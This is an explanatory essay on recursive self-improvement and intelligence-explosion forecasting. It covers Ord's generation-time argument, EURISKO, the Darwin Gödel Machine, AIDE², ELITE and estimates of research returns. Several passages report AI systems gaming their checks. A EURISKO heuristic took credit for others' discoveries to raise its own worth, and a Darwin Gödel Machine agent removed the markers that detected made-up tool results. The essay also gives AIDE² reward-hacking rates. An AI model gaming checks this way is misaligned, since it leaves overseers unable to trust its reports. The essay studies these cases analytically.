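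Suppose, then, that digital researchers had done all the work, and that each doubling of density had doubled their speed or number. Their output would have risen by 100% per doubling, while the effort required rose by 15%. Successive doublings would have taken 2, 1.15, 0.66 and 0.38 years, and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years, not much longer than Solomonoff's four. Put another way, r, the returns to research effort, is about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1.

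That estimate is probably too high, because the measured β includes the help that computers gave. If design software made each engineer a thousand times as productive between 1971 and 2014, the underlying difficulty rose 18,000-fold and r is about 1.5. If it made them a million times as productive, r is about 0.9, and full automation would not have been enough. The true factor is hard to estimate, because nobody could have designed a modern chip by hand for comparison.

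As Ord points out, Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital as well as labour, and a digital engineer still has to wait for somebody to build the factory. A chip with twice as many transistors also doesn't necessarily run an AI researcher twice as fast. The history of chips shows that a loop in which computers improve computers doesn't have to accelerate, but we can't infer from it what would happen if machines did all the research.

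### Why a fixed cycle cannot reach infinity

Solomonoff's shrinking series has another difficulty. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the tenth takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. No one can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, however clever the designers are.

Ord calls the time taken by one trip round the loop the loop's generation time, by analogy with the spread of diseases and the growth of populations. The usual growth equations leave this time out and treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain went straight back into research. Real loops go in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI research, a step can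 take months or years.

If every round takes one year, the loop can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite, however quickly the gains grow.

For example, suppose A starts at 1 and grows each year by the square of its value at the start of that year. It reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five years, and passes ten trillion in the sixth. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after exactly one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

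The argument also holds when rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. If every round takes at least a week, the loop can complete at most about 52 rounds in a year, and A stays finite.

Ord warns against using doubling time as a substitute for generation time. In the example with squares, A doubles once in the first year and more than 20 times in the sixth, so its doubling time shrinks towards zero. But each round still takes a year, and A never reaches infinity.

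### Two conditions for infinite growth

Infinity becomes possible only if the rounds themselves keep getting shorter. Let T_n be the time that round n takes, and ΔA_n the amount that it adds to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- All the rounds together take a finite time, even though there are infinitely many of them. In symbols, ΣT_n converges.
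- All the gains together exceed every limit. In symbols, ΣΔA_n diverges to +∞.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. The proof is that if infinitely many rounds fit before some date and their gains have no limit, A passes every finite level before then. If only finitely many rounds fit, or if the gains have a ceiling, A can't.

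A loop meets the Zeno condition only if its rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. The table shows how many years each of three loops needs to complete a given number of rounds, when the first round takes one year.

| Rounds completed | Every round takes 1 year | Round n takes 1/n years | Each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
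| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.39 | just under 2 |

If round n takes 1/n years, the total time grows slowly but without limit, so the loop never completes infinitely many rounds. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. The two schedules are identical through the second round and only a month apart after the third.

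Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second reaches infinity in finite time, because it meets both conditions while the first fails the Zeno condition.

In practice, though, the first loop grows far faster. If A starts at 1, four rounds of the first loop take just over two years and produce a number with 620 digits. A million rounds of the second take more than 13 years and add about 14 to A, which becomes infinite only after about a century. So progress can be fast even if A can never become infinite. The theorem does show that extrapolating an accelerating curve to a date when it becomes infinite requires an assumption about how short the rounds can get.

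### From human speed to machine speed

If generation time has a minimum, the growth curve of an intelligence explosion should change shape as generation time approaches it. Ord considers it quite plausible that each round will improve AI by about the same percentage, and he describes four phases of an explosion under that assumption.

At first, people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed. Then AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round of improvement. The same percentage gain arrives more and more often, so the growth rate rises, which happens only in this phase. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, the gain from each round shrinks as AI approaches some ceiling, and progress levels off.

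Suppose each round improves AI by 20% and takes six months while people do the work, so AI improves by 44% a year. AI then starts to shorten the rounds, so that each takes 10% less time than the one before. If this continued forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first 50 months go as before. AI completes 17 rounds and becomes about 22 times as capable, and its growth rate rises the whole time. The rounds then reach their minimum length, so AI improves by 20% a month from then on, or almost ninefold a year. At five years, when the first curve reaches infinity, the second is at about 137 times its starting level.

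Anyone watching during those 50 months could fit the data perfectly with a curve that goes to infinity. The forecast would be right for more than four years and then badly wrong, though the world would still be changing quickly after month 50. Ord stresses that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI sped up progress tenfold and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

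For the last phase, Ord borrows an equation that biologists use for populations running out of room:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters and A grows nearly exponentially at the rate k. The percentage growth rate falls to half of k when A reaches half the ceiling, and to a tenth of k when A reaches 90% of it.

The ceiling may be far below the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible program. Progress could also stall because some subjects have too little training data, or because the AI that started the process was limited in some way. So two explosions that begin differently might end at different levels, and progress might resume after the first plateau if somebody finds a better kind of chip or program.

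### What sets the shortest possible round

AI research contains many loops at once, with very different generation times. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving the way developers train a model from scratch takes months, since one training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. In Ord's slowest example, it would take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

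The fastest loop does not necessarily set the pace, because the fast loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same will probably find some improvements and then run out. To improve further, it needs a better model, which comes from a slower loop. The scaffold loop does well on the theorem's Zeno condition but probably fails its boundlessness condition. The chip loop has more room for improvement but takes too long.

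AI could shorten some of the slow steps. If it made training twice as efficient in every round, and developers used the whole gain to finish sooner, a three-month run would shrink to six weeks, then three weeks, then about ten days. If the halving continued, infinitely many runs would fit into six months. But each shorter run would produce a model of about the same capability as the last. If developers instead used the gain to train a more capable model, the run would still take three months. Ord expects training times to reach some minimum in any case.

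Chan and colleagues describe another possible way to avoid the delay, by continuing to improve one model after its main training instead of training a new one from scratch. They say it is unclear how far this can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps would slow progress. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, both for training a model from scratch and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

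## Programs set to improve AI systems, from EURISKO to the agents of 2026

In the chip industry, people designed the chips with help from computers. Since the 1970s, a few researchers have built programs that design improvements to themselves. These experiments are small enough that we can follow the gains from one round to the next.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing whether a change that such a program keeps affects how it produces the next improvement. A program that learns to fix more software bugs has improved, but that gain feeds into further improvements only if the program also becomes better at improving itself.

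### EURISKO and its rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that searched for new mathematical concepts. AM relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. It did well at first, but its progress slowed, apparently because it had no heuristics for the new areas it had reached. The seemingly simple remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject and let EURISKO discover new ones.

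Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stored each concept as a record with many labelled slots, such as its definition, its examples and its "worth", a number from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were stored in the same way, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics as it did on numbers or sets. EURISKO took a task from a ranked list, ran the heuristics that looked relevant, reviewed the results and updated its records.

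One of EURISKO's heuristics recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a rule called H12 by replacing an "and" in the rule's conditions with an "or". The new version seemed relevant much more often but was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and recorded how each performed. One that survived forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This is a small but genuine case of recursive self-improvement, because a failed change affected how the program made later ones.

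EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In the game's national tournament, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO simulated battles between variants of the fleet, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules for the next variants.

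By the 1981 tournament, EURISKO had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and its opponent lost five of 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

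The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes EURISKO had found. It won again in 1982 with nearly the opposite fleet, made up of very fast ships with no armour. Many of its old designs were now illegal or useless, but some general lessons still applied. In 1981 it had learned that the best design was usually close to an extreme without quite reaching it. That improvement made a later one easier, because the rule quickly led to a ship that played a key role in the new fleet.

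About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through EURISKO's output, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He did this roughly a hundred times over the 1,300 hours that EURISKO spent on the game. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. If the same split applied to the work of improving EURISKO, its returns would have had to exceed 2.5, rather than 1, for its own gains to sustain an acceleration.

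### Why EURISKO stalled

EURISKO achieved less in better-explored fields. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also hoped that the program would rewrite the code controlling its own search, but its attempts always introduced bugs.

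One of EURISKO's new heuristics rose to nearly the highest possible worth because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat did not see this at first. Since heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, he finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), emphasise representation, the notation in which a program stores what it knows. AM invented concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a blind change to a two-line definition often produced another meaningful concept. But AM built later concepts out of earlier ones, so its definitions grew longer, and when they reached half a page, most changes produced nonsense.

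From the start, heuristics were harder to change successfully. Many had conditions or actions longer than a page of code, and changing them almost always produced a useless rule. Over six years, Lenat split them into more and more specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three and blind changes began to work again.

EURISKO needed new slots for new subjects, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but it rarely created them. It did so when its circuit designs began to have hundreds of parts, replacing the "parts" slot with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat considered creating slots one of the most important things EURISKO could do.

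So the program's own discoveries led it to problems where its methods worked less well, and it usually needed a person to redesign the notation before it could make much more progress. In terms of Jones's equation, difficulty rose faster than the program's ability to handle it. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. Lenat grew frustrated with encoding the knowledge of each new field by hand and moved on to Cyc, a project to build a very large knowledge base.

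### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models solve much of EURISKO's problem, because they can often make a sensible change to a whole page of code. Since about 2024, researchers have used them to build agents that edit their own scaffolds.

Many of these agents descend from an idea that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber called a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for realistic software. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, replace proof with testing and keep an archive of many agents, instead of only the best one. Their loop works as follows:

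1. The archive starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold for running commands and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. A model reads the records of tasks that the parent failed and proposes a new feature for the scaffold.
4. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
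5. The system tests the child on coding tasks. It adds the child to the archive if the child can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

The language model stayed the same throughout. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Useful changes included finer control over viewing and editing files, and generating several solutions before choosing the best.

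Zhang and colleagues also ran two weakened versions of the system, which help to answer whether one improvement made the next one easier. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, and this version reached about 39% on SWE-bench. Some 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain therefore came from repeated search by an unchanged agent. Improvements did make later ones easier, but this feedback accounted for only about 11 points, little more than a third of the gain.

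The other version had no archive and always modified its latest working agent. It reached only about 23%, because a single poor change could hold back every later agent built on it. Much of the full system's success therefore depended on going back to older agents and trying different changes.

An agent that scores well can still be bad at self-improvement and produce new versions that perform poorly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. That measure is closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion, which is how much an agent contributes to later improvements.

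The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it maintains the archive or selects parents. Later systems can edit more of themselves. In Hyperagents, for example, one agent does the tasks, a second improves the first, and the system can rewrite both. The agent that makes the improvements is therefore no longer fixed, although the people running the experiment still choose the goal.

The system also cheated, much as EURISKO had when one of its heuristics took credit for other rules' discoveries. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tasked the system with stopping its agents from making up results for tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect made-up results.

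### Seven improvements in eight days

A coding agent improves itself only to the extent that better coding makes it better at redesigning agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a more direct approach, using an agent called AIDE² whose task is AI research. AIDE² proposes changes to its own code, tests the modified versions on research tasks, and keeps those that do best on evaluations hidden from the agent. Each version it keeps becomes the starting point for the next round of changes.

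AIDE² found seven successive improvements in eight days without human help, about one every 27 hours. They included a new way of searching for solutions and better ways of compressing and managing the agent's growing memory. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the underlying model did not change.

The gains carried over to new problems. On four benchmarks that the loop had not used, the strongest version matched or beat a research agent that human engineers had built for practical use. The new versions also did less reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, although the loop never selected for this. On a separate set of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

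This is better evidence than a high score on familiar tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) notes that several studies have found that scaffolds tuned on one set of tasks transfer only partly to others. Still, seven improvements in a row don't demonstrate acceleration. If AIDE² were getting better at improving itself, the gaps between improvements should shrink or the gains should grow, but seven cases are too few to tell a modest trend from chance.

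### The cost of checking each change

Testing every candidate takes a lot of computing. *The RSI Tax* (2026) measures the resources self-improvement uses beyond the ordinary work and divides them into three main parts: verifying, exploring and writing. Verifying means testing the current version or a candidate. Exploring means gathering and analysing experience to propose a change, and writing means making the change to the code, notes or memory.

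*递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of the field from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that verification made up between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of each round. This severely limits the gains from better ideas. If an improved agent could explore and write at no cost but had to verify as before, the cost of a round would fall by at most 25%, and by only 6% where verification took the largest share.

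A better agent might also reduce the computing needed for verification by finishing the test tasks more efficiently. But the savings have to make up for the computing used to improve the agent. Suppose a round of self-improvement uses 50 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and the new version saves 10,000 tokens on each task. The agent must then do 5,000 tasks to recover the tokens used. An agent that will do a million tasks would save far more than it used, but one that another model will replace next month may not do enough tasks to break even. According to Huxiu, simpler methods could save 66% to 71% of the tokens.

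*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes ELITE, a system that removes most of the checking. In each round, ELITE proposes several changes to the same parent and tries them in parallel. It discards any child that fails a basic check, then compares the code of the rest and combines their compatible ideas into one new change to the parent. It does not test these children on coding tasks or choose a winner. If the combined version fails a final check, ELITE keeps the parent.

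On SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, ELITE raised the starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but ELITE's generation time was about a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's and a third of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's.

ELITE can do without task scores because its model can judge much of a change's value by reading the code. Without scores, though, a change can pass every basic check and still make the agent worse. This seems to matter little over a few rounds, but such mistakes could accumulate in a long chain of improvements. Someone still has to test the final agent to find out whether the loop worked.

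### Why a fixed model should run out of improvements

All the language-model agents so far edit the software around a model, called the scaffold, but not the model itself. A good scaffold lets a model use more of its ability by giving it the right files, keeping a record of what it has tried and running its code before it answers. Once the scaffold does these things well, a growing share of the remaining failures are mistakes the model makes even with good tools and information.

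Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks with its first scaffold and could solve 90% with the best possible one. If each round of editing closes a third of the remaining gap to 90%, the scores are 60%, 70%, 76.7%, 81.1% and 84.1%. Every round improves the agent, but each gain is a third smaller than the one before. The gains would stop shrinking only if the agent's ability to find improvements grew fast enough to make up for there being fewer useful ones left.

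The evidence fits this picture fairly well. *SIA*, which describes a system that changes both scaffolds and models, notes that scaffold edits mostly concern routine software matters, such as reading a model's output correctly or retrying a failed step. They rarely add new reasoning about the subject of a task. ELITE and its two rivals search in quite different ways, but their final scores on SWE-bench Pro are within three points of one another. This suggests a shared limit, which could come from the model or from the benchmark, where no agent can score above 100%.

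A new model can make more difference than many rounds of editing. In the ELITE comparison, the starting agent solved 60% of SWE-bench Pro before any self-improvement. The original Darwin Gödel Machine reached only 50% on an easier benchmark, after two weeks of self-improvement with a model from 2024. The benchmarks and starting scaffolds differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but most of the progress between the two experiments probably came from outside the self-improvement loop.

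The strongest argument against a fixed limit is that a better scaffold might let an agent find improvements that were previously out of reach. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the model to a worker's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where building a better lathe lets the same hands make tools that were impossible before. By the paper's criterion, self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. EURISKO's new slots did enlarge the set, but they came too rarely to sustain acceleration.

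The claim that scaffolds can enlarge the set fast enough is still a hypothesis, which the paper proposes to test by holding the model fixed and varying only the scaffold. The result would matter for safety as well as forecasting. Developers usually schedule new safety assessments around model training, so if a frozen model could keep gaining ability through its scaffold, those assessments would miss the gains.

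### A model that edits its own weights

Changing the model itself should raise the limit. Developers normally do this by training, in which an algorithm calculates how to adjust each of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a different method, self-rewriting. An open model with 27 billion weights has access to those weights and its graded answers, and can run itself. It works out why it is failing, edits some of the weights, tests the result on practice problems and submits the edits that help.

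One such edit made the model 6.6 percentage points more accurate on math problems it had never seen. Its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. Huxiu describes another test in which the model repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%. The improvement from an edit is in the weights, so the model doesn't need extra computation for longer reasoning when it later answers questions.

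This goes beyond editing a scaffold, but it is still far from the loop in Good's argument. Performance can rise eight times in a row even if each gain is smaller than the last and the results are approaching a ceiling. The model also became better at mathematics, which is a different skill from finding faults in its own weights. Self-rewriting would feed back on itself only if each edit made the next diagnosis more accurate or made larger changes possible.

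The most important result may be that only the largest model in one family improved, while the smaller ones either made no edit or damaged themselves. Someone who tested only the smaller models could have concluded that the method didn't work.

### Research without a ready-made test

To build a better model, developers need new training methods as well as good scaffolds and small edits to weights. A program can't find such methods merely by raising a score on a list of short tasks. Somebody has to form an idea, design experiments to test it, and interpret the results correctly.

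In the experiments described so far, people supplied the goal and most of the ways of judging success. Coding benchmarks come with tests that show whether a change works, and the self-rewriting model received graded answers. AIDE² comes closest to real research, but it too works on a suite of tasks its developers chose.

Huxiu concludes that AI has improved parts of itself but that the full loop has not yet closed. It says the signs of a new stage would be a system that poses its own questions, keeps making real gains over many rounds and lowers the cost of the next round. AIDE² and self-rewriting both made gains over several rounds. ELITE made the rounds faster, but that speedup came from its designers, not from the loop.

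Checking a new research idea is also usually harder than running a set of coding tasks. If an AI company let its models build each experiment on the conclusions of the last, one false success could waste many later experiments. If people had to check every conclusion to prevent this, they would again be doing a slow part of the loop.

Before AI can do all this, researchers at AI companies can choose the questions and check the answers while agents do the engineering, which may speed up the work considerably. But as long as people do part of the research, the threshold for returns stays above 1.

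Later models could quickly change this assessment. When models rewrote their own scaffolds, the smaller ones gained nothing and the largest improved itself, so progress did not come in equal steps as models grew. If research skill develops in the same way, we can infer little from one model's failures about how its successor will do. A model that could reliably invent better training methods would also avoid the limit on scaffold editing, because each success would help produce a more capable model for the next round.

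## Whether past AI software research shows rising or falling returns

AI software has been getting more efficient for decades, and until recently people did nearly all of the research behind it. The record of that research is the main evidence about r, the returns to research effort. It covers thousands of researchers over many years, a far larger sample than a few agents rewriting their own scaffolds, but nobody kept it to measure r.

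To estimate r, researchers need data on efficiency and research effort over time. They then look for the value of r at which the effort data best explain the efficiency data.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest way to estimate r is to count doublings. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. When both grow exponentially, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives the same answer.

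Erdil and colleagues try this on Stockfish, a free chess program with unusually detailed records. Its developers estimate how many rating points each update adds, and Erdil and colleagues use a known relationship between ratings and computing time to convert those points into a gain in efficiency. They measure effort by counting the tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so r is 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4.

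That would put chess programming far above the threshold of 1, but it is probably wrong, because simple division assumes that a burst of progress can continue indefinitely. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. With those values, increasing effort by 23% a year can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. Stockfish improved nearly three times as fast, helped by a jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

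The standard error of the fitted estimate is 0.15, so the true value could easily be slightly above 1.

### The first estimates for AI software

Few fields have records like Stockfish's. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in each field. They started with a wide range of possible values, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and narrowed it to those that fitted the data.

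| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources. SAT solvers look for a way to make a long logical formula true.

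A field can have a high r even if it progresses slowly. Linear programming took more than six years to double its efficiency, but the number of people working on it also grew slowly, so its r is close to that of much faster fields. In image recognition, efficiency doubled every nine months while the number of authors doubled about every 13 months.

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for logic-puzzle solvers is entirely above 1, and those programs have little in common with language models. Epoch AI, which produced these estimates, gives more weight to chess, where the data are best, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* It considers returns above 1 very plausible for software in general, but doesn't think the evidence for an explosion driven by software alone is strong.

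### From image recognition to modern AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, extrapolates from these fields to the AI systems that might one day do the research. Its main evidence is the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. It adds a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems typically rose by 28% a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4.

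Eth and Davidson then argue that the measured values of r are too low for modern AI. The measurements leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better scaffolds, and don't fully count new abilities. Each omission might justify doubling r, so their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the historical period but would stay fixed in the case they are considering.

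In a second report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time:

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after their main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | reduced by a quarter | 3 |
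| Researchers can no longer move on to larger computers | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Further progress gets harder before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 ratio comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months, using a fixed level of accuracy, which leaves out algorithms that help only at larger scales. Applying only this ratio to the original estimate would cut r from 1.4 to 0.8.

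The final figure of 1.2 is close to the starting point, but it depends more on the adjustments than on the measurement. The doubling in the second step, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more. With 1.7 in place of 2, the same steps give an r of about 1.0, and without the doubling they give 0.6.

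Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the central values of these estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for image recognition, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant of the three fields, and this result is evidence for accelerating returns. But the ranges cover only the uncertainty within the estimation model, and would be wider if they allowed for errors in the data or the equation.

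### Errors in the measures of effort and progress

Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of different people who published papers in a field, as Erdil and colleagues had done. An error in the level of this number wouldn't matter much, because r depends on how fast the number grows. If the true number of researchers were always twice the number of authors, the estimate of r would be the same.

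The estimate of r is wrong if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who did the work. Language models, for instance, use methods from other branches of AI. Counting only language researchers overstates the growth in effort and makes the estimate too low if those other branches grew more slowly, or too high if they grew faster. Estimates for new fields are often too low, because these fields start with so few people that their numbers multiply quickly. The estimate would also be too low if the average author contributed less as a field expanded.

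Measures of progress could also be too high or too low. Existing estimates use training efficiency, the computing power needed to produce a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power each one uses while it works. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the computing power needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of only two to four. Counting only the computing power used to run models could therefore cut r by as much as half, from 1.4 to about 0.7, though Forethought settles on 1 before counting other savings.

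On the other hand, most estimates of r ignore the improvements developers make after training. They also count only efficiency gains on tasks AI could already do, although its usefulness has come mainly from doing new things. Both omissions make the estimates too low.

### Growing computers and an overstretched equation

The growth of computing power is the clearest source of upward bias. Researchers in all these fields had bigger computers every year, so they could run more experiments and try methods that would have been useless on smaller machines. Counting only researchers as input attributes these gains to them. Suppose efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, but one of those efficiency doublings was due to bigger computers. The measured r would be 1.5, although the researchers' own work would account for an r of only 1.

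Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when it uses little. This may be a general pattern. According to Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

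If computing power were fixed, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates suggest. How much lower depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

The equation itself causes another upward bias. Economists developed it for research workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, but full automation could multiply research labour hundreds of times within months. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at once, even though some experiments can start only after others have finished. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so ten years of research would take less than a day. The faster the workforce grows, the more the equation is likely to overstate the pace of progress.

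Nobody has measured most of these errors, so there is no good way to estimate their net effect. The record makes an r above 1 plausible, and somewhat more likely than not for language models if computing power keeps growing as it did. It is much weaker evidence about a case in which computing power is fixed and AI suddenly multiplies the workforce.

### Simulating what happens after automation

Even a precise value of r would leave open how much progress follows. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company first has AI that can do all of its research, with 30 AI systems replacing each person and each one thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the amount of computing power stays the same. The simulation draws values for four quantities from these ranges:

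| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The initial speed-up is a one-time gain from the much larger workforce. After that, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The last quantity, p, resembles λ but accounts for research needing computing power as well as labour. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.

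In this simulation, r also falls by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do on the available computers. That limit is especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns. They guess that the best possible software would need 10,000 to ten billion times less computation than the brain.

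The next table shows three runs with the same eightfold initial speed-up, a p of 0.3 and a limit 11 years of AI progress away. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency had been doubling every three months and accounted for half of AI progress, so they count eight doublings as one year of AI progress.

| | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |
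| Fifth doubling | 20 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Tenth doubling | 46 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| Doublings in the first year | about 12 | 35 | 82 |
| Years of AI progress in the first year | 1.5 | 4.4 | 10 |

All three companies begin at eight times the old pace. Progress at the first slows immediately, but its tenth doubling still takes half as long as a doubling did before automation.

In the middle run, progress accelerates for about five months, until r falls below 1. It peaks at nearly 11 times the old pace, but the initial jump accounts for a factor of eight and the feedback loop for only about 1.3. In the third run, most of the speedup comes from the feedback loop, and the company nearly reaches the limits of software within a year.

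Across all its runs, the simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress will. The chance of at least three years of progress within four months is about 40%, and the chance of at least ten years is about 10%. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

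The probability that progress accelerates is also about 60% in the simulation, but it is a separate quantity from the 60% figure. With an initial speed-up of 32 and an r of 0.8, three years of progress take about 200 days, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

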